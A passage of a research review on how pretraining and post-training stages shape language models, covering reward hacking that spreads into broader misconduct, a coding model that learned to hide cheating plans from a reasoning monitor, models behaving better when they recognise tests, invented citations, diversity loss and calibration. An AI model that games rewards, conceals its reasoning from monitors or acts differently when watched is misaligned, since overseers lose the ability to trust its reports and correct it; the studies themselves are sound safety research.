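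Three measures reduced or prevented the spread: stopping the cheating, making the prompts in the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. The cheating was the same with and without permission, so what the model learned from it must have depended on whether it broke a rule. A later section compares this with the broad misconduct that can follow narrow fine-tuning.

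The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can cause such a spread under conditions close to a developer's real training. It does not show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks vulnerable to cheating.

Developers can look for cheating in a model's written reasoning, but training can make that reasoning less informative. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its plans. Reasoning that shows no plans to cheat after such training is therefore weak evidence that the model did the work honestly.

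### Recognising tests

A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They found that during an experimental reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities, the rate at which the model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. They also found evidence that models break rules covertly less often when they think they are being tested.

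The rise occurred within one stage, so earlier training alone cannot explain it. However, the measure depends on what the model writes in its reasoning. A model that reasons at greater length has more chances to mention a test, and a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The increase could therefore reflect both better recognition of tests and a greater tendency to mention them.

### Reinforcement learning and the Gemini comparison

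In Google DeepMind's 2026 comparison, Gemini models with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cheated and showed signs of recognising tests about as often as the production versions. This suggests that reinforcement learning may not add much to either behaviour.

The findings are compatible if the SFT data had already passed on habits that earlier models learned through reinforcement learning. Different rewards could also explain the discrepancy. Anthropic's researchers chose tasks that rewarded cheating, and a run with fewer loopholes would reinforce cheating less.

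The Gemini comparison measures each model only twice, after SFT and at the end of production training, so it cannot show whether a behaviour rose during reinforcement learning and later fell. Testing only the finished model reveals even less about where its behaviour came from. If a finished model uses a password without permission, the cause might be a reward for completing tasks by any means, demonstrations from an earlier model that did the same, or instructions that left the limits unclear.

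## What happens to the variety of answers and the model's confidence in them?

Post-trained models give less varied answers than base models, and models from different companies often give the same answer. Their confidence also becomes a less reliable sign of whether they are right. In the open models that researchers have tested at each stage, SFT usually reduces variety the most, while preference optimisation and reinforcement learning do more to make confidence less reliable.

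### Measuring variety in bits

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = − Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. Four equally likely answers give 2 bits, the same as two coin tosses. If one answer has a probability of 0.99 and the other three share the rest, the entropy is only about 0.1 bits.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for a one-word reply. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees named. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80 per cent of replies, and when the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. People vary more. In 20 categories that also appear in an older survey of US students, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers but 36 per cent of the students' first responses.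 The comparison is only approximate because the students were listing as many examples as they could.

Longer answers are harder to compare than single words, which can be matched exactly. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues used about 26,000 open-ended queries and found that models repeated themselves and, to an even greater degree, resembled one another. They judged similarity with embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. As Parikh recounts, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later showed that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of genuinely different answers counted as similar under the study's threshold, though part of the effect survived their stricter test.

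Parikh also sampled successive checkpoints from four open model families, three of which have published intermediate stages. The table gives entropy, which measures how much a checkpoint's answers vary, and surprisal, which measures how far they are from the other models' answers. Surprisal is the average of −log₂ q(a), where q(a) is roughly the share of the 105 models' answers that match the checkpoint's answer a, so each extra bit means the answers are, on average, half as common among the other models.

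| Model | Measure (bits) | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Surprisal | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Entropy | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Surprisal | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Entropy | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Surprisal | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Entropy | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

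The largest change came during SFT in all three families. Later stages reduced both measures a little further in the OLMo models, while Tülu 3 moved slightly away from the common answers.

### What the base model already prefers

Part of the fall from 5.88 to 2.44 bits comes from OLMo learning to answer at all, so the fall doesn't show that SFT changed the relative likelihood of its answers.

To separate the two effects, Parikh measured the probability each checkpoint gave to about six candidate answers per category, taken from the 105 models' most common answers. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. SFT did not raise that figure. In OLMo 3.1 32B it was 68 per cent both before and after SFT, although the favourite's share of the candidates' total probability grew from 0.44 to 0.58. The models therefore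 largely had their order of preference before SFT, which made them answer and concentrated their choices.

These rankings include only the six candidate answers. The instruction data in OLMo 3's mid-training may also contribute to the preference. Word frequency explains little of it, because only 14 of the 96 categories had a favourite that was the most frequent word among the answers given.

"Serendipity" seems to have a different origin. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but the SFT checkpoint produced it 14 per cent of the time, more than any other word. DPO then cut this to 7 per cent, and reinforcement learning to 2 per cent. In some SFT examples, the model calls an artificial random-word tool, which returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh treats the link as a correlation, because nobody has retrained the model without those examples.

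Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested more directly what SFT can introduce. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 LIMA examples and 30 metaphors, then asked it for metaphors about five other subjects. For four of the five, the model favoured a particular comparison that was not in the 30 metaphors. They then added one metaphor for each subject and trained again.

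- When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of responses, depending on the subject.
- When it used the sixth most common comparison, the figure was 1 to 12 per cent.
- When it compared the subject to food, the model ignored it. After training on "Time is a sandwich", it still called time a river 48 per cent of the time.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their own results suggest a weaker conclusion, because five to seven copies were enough to teach the model the sandwich metaphor. Real SFT datasets contain millions of examples and can repeat a pattern far more often. For example, in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, with a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training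 data.

### Which stage removes the variety

The first widely read account of reduced variety came in 2022, when the pseudonymous writer janus described how text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, gave nearly the same response again and again, and called this "mode collapse". janus blamed RLHF, but later added a correction because OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their responses varied less, both to a single prompt and from one prompt to another. This comparison doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. In 2025 Peter West and Christopher Potts measured the effect of post-training as a whole by comparing base models with aligned ones, and found that the base models did better on tasks that call for randomness or creativity.

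Later studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mingyi Liu found in 2026 that SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all answers to the same question had the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras took 16 responses per prompt from 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, on 15 tasks ranging from programming to stories, and measured the average distance between the responses' embeddings. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

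| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Two teacher models wrote the reasoning for Think's SFT, while Instruct's SFT data came from a wider range of sources. Instruct SFT began from the Think SFT checkpoint and recovered some of the variety that checkpoint had lost, leaving more for DPO to remove. Studying only Think would therefore suggest that SFT caused the loss, and miss the large contribution DPO makes in Instruct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT can increase or reduce variety, bringing a model that starts out too uniform or too varied closer to the variety of the target data.

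The breadth of the data could plausibly explain the difference between Think and Instruct, but Karouzos and colleagues compared finished checkpoints and did not retrain the model with more teachers. Turning off Think's written reasoning when it answered did not restore the variety, which rules out the reasoning format as the cause.

The narrowing affects meaning more than wording, so it is easy to miss. Across the 16 responses, the effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final models, but the range of vocabulary stayed the same or grew.

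### Typicality bias in preference data

Preference optimisation can reduce variety even when no rater wants uniform answers. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed that this happens because raters tend to favour the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that collecting more preferences doesn't remove this typicality bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it.

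The reweighting formula for RLHF shows what the bias does. Suppose several responses are equally good, and the reward for each is α log π₀(y | x), so that it depends only on how likely the reference model finds the response. The optimum becomes

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) / Z(x)

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3. Three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would end up at about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, and the entropy would fall from 1.5 bits to 0.9. This is the same as sampling the original model at a temperature of one third.

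Typicality bias cannot directly explain why answers become less varied during SFT, because the SFT loss contains no preferences. It may still contribute indirectly if preference-trained models wrote the SFT responses.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for several jokes with their probabilities, instead of just one joke, and draws one from the list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities."

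A model can often describe a range of answers that it cannot produce by repeated sampling. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, more than 94 per cent of calls returned the same one. On some prompts, the preferred option's log-probability was more than 14 higher than the alternative's, making it over a million times as likely. Even at a temperature of 2, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

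Simply asking for an unusual answer works less well. When Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44 per cent of the replies were "durian" and 34 per cent were "rambutan".

### When less variety is an improvement

Losing variety can be harmless. A user usually wants one good answer, and much of a base model's variety consists of bad ones. For example, a base model might answer a sum correctly half the time and give eight different wrong answers the rest of the time. Training that removes the wrong answers reduces variety without doing harm.

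Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss of variety came from removing wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety among all responses and again among the correct ones only. If training had merely removed errors, the correct responses would be as varied as before. Any loss that remained among them was real narrowing, and its share of the total loss depended heavily on the task. On HumanEval, a programming test, it was less than 10 per cent. It was 38 per cent on another programming test, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, and 83 per cent on instructions with checkable requirements.

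No program can sort good stories from bad. The final Think and Instruct models lost 63 per cent of the base model's variety, but a language model judged their stories better than the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety and did no better than the base model. A reader who wants a single story is better off with the Think or Instruct model.

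Reduced variety becomes a problem when many people use the same model, or when a question has several defensible answers. A 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites, found that AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. The Think model lost 78 per cent of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures cannot show which viewpoints disappeared.

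Narrowing also weakens the common check of asking a model the same question several times and trusting the majority answer. On TruthfulQA, the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than a single answer because the models kept repeating the same misconception.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 70 per cent of the questions it answers with 70 per cent confidence. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can use the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. For open questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

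Pretraining gives a model a reason to be calibrated. Take a set of questions with two possible answers, where the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60 per cent of the time. Its average loss is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696

Lowering the model's confidence to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that such an easy improvement rarely remains after pretraining, provided the model can predict its answer before it starts writing.

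One study tested four model families with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but instruction-tuned versions were not. Base models that reasoned step by step were not reliably calibrated either, presumably because such a model can't predict its answer before it has worked through the steps.

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. OpenAI compared only two checkpoints, so the results don't show which stage of post-training caused the change.

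More recent comparisons suggest that calibration worsens in the stages after SFT. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than the DPO version. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data, and only SFT produced good calibration. However, that experiment started from a finished instruct model, and for two of the tasks the rejected response in each DPO pair was an empty string, unlike in ordinary preference data. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) started from base models and found that reinforcement learning with GRPO raised accuracy more than SFT did but left the models overconfident, while SFT gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data.

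The training objectives may explain this. Suppose answer A is right on 60 per cent of a certain kind of question and answer B on the rest, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If correct answers are rewarded instead, choosing A 60 per cent of the time gives an average reward of 0.52, while always choosing A gives 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore favours complete certainty about an answer that is wrong 40 per cent of the time, which also removes variety. This is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that answers were firmer but hardly more accurate after post-training.

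*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* reports that once a base model has written out its reasoning, it often gives its final answer a probability above 0.99, so RLVR has few moderately confident attempts to reinforce.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that confident errors in Tülu 3 rose from 0.28 per cent of answers in the base model to 1.16 per cent after SFT. DPO and RLVR added more in the Llama and Mistral models tested. However, confident errors can rise even if calibration stays perfect, because the model may give more answers with high confidence. A perfectly calibrated model should get about one answer wrong in every 100 it gives with 99 per cent confidence, so it should get about ten wrong if it gives 1,000 such answers.

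### Invented citations

A model can also sound more certain than it should by citing sources that do not exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured this at four training stages in Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and main analyses before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third asked for sources that do not exist.

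The first hypothesis was that invented citations would increase most on questions about obscure sources. If training rewards answers that look well sourced, inventing a citation raises the reward most when a real one exists but the model can't produce it. On those questions, the estimated share of responses with at least one invented citation rose steeply, from 4.8 per cent in the base models to 56.7 per cent in the final ones. But it also rose on the other questions, and the difference in slope between obscure and well-known sources was not statistically significant. After Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the rise was slightly less steep for obscure sources than for well-known ones.

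Most of the increase in invented citations came during SFT. Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented citation were about 10 times as high after SFT and 17 times after DPO, and they did not rise further in the final models.

The base models seldom cite anything, so their low rates are not evidence of honesty. In OLMo 2, 5.3 per cent of the base model's responses contained a citation, compared with 76.3 per cent of the final model's. Part of the increase therefore comes from learning to write answers that include sources.

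The results supported the second hypothesis, that asking for sources would increase invented citations more in post-trained models. The table gives the estimated share of responses with an invented citation.

| Checkpoints | Question alone | With a request for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

When the prompt asked for a longer answer but did not mention sources, the rate in the post-trained models was about 45 per cent, so length explains only part of the effect. The Qwen2.5-72B base model, one of the added checkpoints, behaved like the post-trained models, and its rate rose from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent.

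Naboulsi then tested whether a careless evaluator would reward this behaviour. A simple classifier, given only surface features of the citations and not whether the sources existed, chose the final OLMo 2 model's responses over the base model's 86 per cent of the time. When both responses had the same number of citations, this fell to 52 per cent, close to chance. Raters who value citations without checking them could therefore encourage a model to cite more, whether or not the sources are real.

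The exact rates are uncertain because a language model with web search judged most of the citations. Its verdicts shifted towards "fabricated" partway through the study, and when one person checked by hand, about 22 per cent of the pipeline's "fabricated" verdicts were wrong. The large differences between base and post-trained models are more certain. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation, because a model that follows a request for sources but cannot look them up would produce the same results. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training, for example by penalising citations that a program cannot find.

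## How much of the final behaviour is decided in pretraining?

Following one model through its training stages shows when a behaviour appears, but a behaviour that first appears after SFT may still depend on the pretraining data. To measure that dependence, researchers need to change the pretraining and repeat the same later training, or keep the base model and change the later training. Few groups have done this, because changing pretraining usually means training another model on billions of tokens. They found that pretraining can change how a finished assistant behaves and how easily later training alters that behaviour. None found a trait that later training could not change at all.

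### Separating the base model from its post-training

Comparing released models cannot show how much of the final behaviour is decided in pretraining, because developers differ in their pretraining text, model design and post-training all at once. Suppose one company combines base model A with post-training recipe X, and another combines base model B with recipe Y. The table gives invented percentages of responses that show some trait.

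| | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 40 | 20 |
| Base model B | 30 | 10 |

TheVALUES for the trait in the two released models are 40 per cent and 10 per cent. The two unreleased combinations show that the base model accounts for 10 points of this difference and the recipe for 20. These shares are fixed only because switching recipes has the same effect on both base models. If recipe Y lowered the trait by 20 points in A but by 2 in B, pretraining would have no fixed share.

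In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itay Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied more than 30 cognitive biases in language models. These are systematic errors of judgement like those people make, such as preferring a treatment described by its survival rate to the same treatment described by its death rate. The researchers swapped instruction datasets between base models, which they call cross-tuning, and repeated the training with different random seeds. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

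Base models differ in design as well as pretraining text, so cross-tuning cannot show which difference produced the biases. The result also doesn't carry over to every trait. Huang and Cai's two models were both post-trained from Llama 3.1 8B but deferred to the user on quite different questions.

### Harmful text in the pretraining data

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues (2023) scored the pretraining text for faults such as toxicity. Automated classifiers, not people, gave the scores. In the most successful method, the researchers put one marker before text that scored well and another before text that scored badly, so the model could learn from the bad text and still distinguish it from the good. When generating text, they prompted the model with the first marker. These models, with roughly 100 million parameters, wrote less toxic text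 than models that learned from the scores only in later fine-tuning. The experiment did not test them after the post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters and did follow them through later training. They rated the harmfulness of web text from 0 to 5 and had another model rewrite much of the harmful material. For instance, an old postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The worst material became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and articles explaining why such requests cause harm. They also inserted a warning marker throughout the harmful passages.

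The base model pretrained on ordinary data completed harmful prompts 44 per cent of the time, and the one pretrained on the changed data 11 per cent. After instruction tuning that included refusals, both complied with almost no harmful requests, so a developer who tested them at that point would have missed the effect of pretraining. After further fine-tuning on the GSM8K maths problems, which have nothing to do with safety, the first model complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests and the second with 8.4 per cent.

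They also added the data changes one at a time, without the warning markers, and measured compliance after the same maths training.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of moderately harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals based on the most harmful text added | 25.1% |
| Moral explanations added | 20.0% |

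Removing harmful text without replacing it made the result slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to such text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Google DeepMind similarly found that replacing bad responses in Gemini's SFT data worked but deleting them did not.

The warning markers account for much of the difference between 20.0 and 8.4 per cent, but that comparison is less well controlled. Later training differed slightly because the models with markers in pretraining were also given some in instruction tuning. A separate test supports introducing the markers early, since using them only in instruction tuning left compliance at about 30 per cent.

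### Text about AI systems

Pretraining data also contains a lot of writing about AI, including fiction about hostile machines and research on how models might deceive their developers. A model that learns from this how an AI assistant is likely to behave may behave the same way when it writes as the Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

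One model was pretrained on ordinary data. A second was pretrained without the 9.3 per cent of the data that a word-based filter flagged as being about AI. Two others were pretrained with added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose either well or badly.

The test contained 4,174 questions that each offer an AI two courses of action. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers based the synthetic documents on the questions drawn from articles, with an average of nearly 3,000 documents per question for each kind of behaviour. They wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks, so these questions better test whether the effect generalises. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

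| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary data chose the bad action on 34 per cent of the article questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model pretrained with the good examples. This is the best evidence so far that pretraining text about AI can still affect an assistant's behaviour after substantial post-training.

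The evidence that bad examples cause lasting harm is weaker. Their effect on the base model was small and did not appear on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, but did not test this. Adding the bad examples only near the end of pretraining did produce a lasting increase in bad choices.

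The models may have learned something fairly narrow from the good examples. Stories about kind AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, helped much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions. Those documents barely changed the models' scores on a test of the five main human personality traits, and they did not protect the models from the broad misconduct that fine-tuning on narrowly unsafe data can cause.

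The safety examples in the post-training data mostly concerned toxic content and help with dangerous activities, whereas the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. The experiment therefore shows that a tendency from pretraining can survive post-training aimed at other problems. SFT on decisions like those in the test might have brought all the models to similar scores. The experiment also had only one pretraining run per condition, and a choice between two written options is limited evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

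### The last part of pretraining

Adding the good examples late worked nearly as well as including them throughout training. When Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of them after mid-training, in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training, the post-trained model chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 13.2 per cent for a model trained on ten times as many such tokens throughout.

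*Similar Models Learn Differently* examines this last part of pretraining more closely. The researchers made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind: ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, writing about values and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then received the same SFT and the same DPO on UltraFeedback.

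After SFT, the web and safety versions were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. To measure what happened next, the researchers calculated

E = R(after SFT) − R(after the next stage)

where R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. This separates the refusals that a model loses from the number it had to begin with. DPO removed 32.2 points from the web version and 24.0 from the safety version. The writing about values contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so copied phrases are unlikely to explain the result.

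Training without preference data also reduced refusal. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the two SFT models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both models reached about 59 per cent accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 points in the safety version.

The order of the training data also mattered. Two further copies trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, DPO removed about 21 points from the copy that trained on the safety text last and 36 from the copy that trained on it first.

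These results are hard to express as a percentage contribution from pretraining, because the last 500 million tokens had almost no visible effect after SFT but changed the effect of the next stage. They also did not improve the model's judgement about requests. The safety version refused more harmless requests as well, and a classifier for harmful content found at most a weak difference between the versions.

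The effect shrank when the same 500 million tokens followed a longer pretraining run.

| Tokens before the final window | Window as a share of those tokens | Refusal saved by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

The middle figure varied so much between random seeds that the true effect might be zero. If the effect depends on the amount of safety text relative to pretraining, a model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text for the full effect. Mid-training stages can be that large (OLMo 3's used 100 billion tokens, about 1.7 per cent of its pretraining), but safety text would normally be only a small part of the mix.

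The threshold probably depends on the trait. In *Alignment Pretraining*, 500 million tokens, about 0.09 per cent of the model's training tokens, changed its decisions. A similar share in the middle row had an uncertain effect on refusals.

### Value biases in reward models

Pretraining can also influence preference optimisation through the reward model, which developers usually build from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built from Meta's Llama and some from Google's Gemma.

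Researchers gave each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version favoured variants of "Love". Across 54 such prompts, the Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma models to words about relationships. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

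The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to these words, before any instruction tuning. It is not limited to small models. To compare larger instruction-tuned versions, Christian and colleagues calculated for each token

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is its probability in the Gemma model and q its probability in the Llama model. The first factor keeps the measure from giving weight to tokens that neither model would produce. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally widened with size.

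To see whether preference data removes the bias, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With 100,000 or more comparisons from another dataset, the gap largely disappeared. But reward models built from Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 comparisons.

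A large gap between Llama and Gemma remained even in reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method also preserves the model's ability to generate text, which might keep more of its original preferences in place, so ordinary reward models may lose the bias with fewer comparisons.

The controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models, so they show that a bias in the starting model persists. The evidence linking that bias to pretraining is the matching probabilities. Scores for single words are also only an indirect measure of the advice an assistant gives.

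If the bias carries over to longer responses, RLHF could compound it. Suppose the reference model assigns "Freedom" twice the probability of "Love", and a reward model built from it scores "Freedom" 0.5 higher. With β = 0.5, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7), raising them from 2:1 to about 5.4:1. A stronger KL penalty would not remove the original preference, because the reference model already has it.

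### Tool use before post-training

Base models can already do some of what an agent does. Agents still seem to depend on post-training more than chatbots do, because they have to issue commands in an exact format, read the results and decide what to do next. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects.

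The base model continued a log of an agent at work rather than a chat. An instruction-tuned model had written the first three steps. The software ran each command the base model wrote and added the result to the log. If the base model repeated a command or tried to finish without editing anything, it got one hint.

The researchers followed their own 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of pretraining. Between the first and second stages, the share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78 to 97.06 per cent, and the share of steps the software could read rose from 88.81 to 99.41 per cent. The second stage introduced question-and-answer and instruction data, but no records of agents at work. It also used better text and a falling learning rate, so the instruction data may not be the only cause of the improvement.

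After the second stage, the model issued correct commands but solved only 10.15 per cent of the problems. The third stage added agent records and longer texts, and the figure rose to 27.30 per cent. The model now edited files and tested its changes more often, and was less likely to repeat the same commands. Further long-context training raised the success rate only slightly, to 30.65 per cent.

Qin and colleagues also compared two released base models with their post-trained versions.

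| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 34.23% | 49.40% | 37.70% | 74.00% |
| Tests its changes | 85.90% | 96.80% | 76.80% | 99.77% |
| Makes a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.80% | 63.78% | 28.28% | 57.27% |
| Formally submits a solution | 20.57% | 52.17% | 26.81% | 89.02% |

The base models usually tested their work but often failed to recover from a failed test or to finish. The post-trained versions ran in ordinary agent software, without the opening steps that the base models were given from another model, so the differences do not measure exactly what post-training added. Those opening steps also showed the base models what an agent's work looks like. The results therefore show that the base models could produce much of this behaviour when the context called for it, but not that they would act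 as agents when simply given a task.

### Learning that shows only after fine-tuning

Pretraining can prepare a model for a task without improving its score on that task until the model is fine-tuned. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and compared each with its untuned version. One task was MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The untuned checkpoints did not improve on MNLI at any point in pretraining, even though the prompts contained four solved examples. After fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones, up to a point late in pretraining.

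Fine-tuning did not improve performance on tasks the model had already learned in pretraining, such as choosing a sensible ending for a short description. Testing the base model can therefore underestimate what it learned in pretraining, and the gain during fine-tuning can make SFT seem to have taught more than it did.

*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Akter and colleagues that ran the reverse experiment, moving examples of reasoning from pretraining to a later stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same examples did not fully recover the benefit of including them in pretraining.

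### Do models resist later training?

Jiaming Ji and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that post-trained models tend to return to the behaviour they had after pretraining. They trained models towards a desired behaviour and then fine-tuned them away from it. Performance fell quickly at first, then more slowly once the models were close to their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

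Their explanation treats a model as a means of compressing its training data. Text with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a lower loss means better compression. In a simplified version of the argument, training minimises the combined total

N₁L₁ + N₂L₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of tokens in pretraining and post-training, and L₁ and L₂ the losses per token. At the minimum, a small change in the weights leaves the total almost unchanged, so

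ΔL₂ ≈ −(N₁/N₂) · ΔL₁

If there is a thousand times more pretraining text than post-training text, a change of 1 in the post-training loss comes with a change of only 0.001 in the pretraining loss. Further fine-tuning should therefore disturb what the model learned in post-training far more than what it learned in pretraining.

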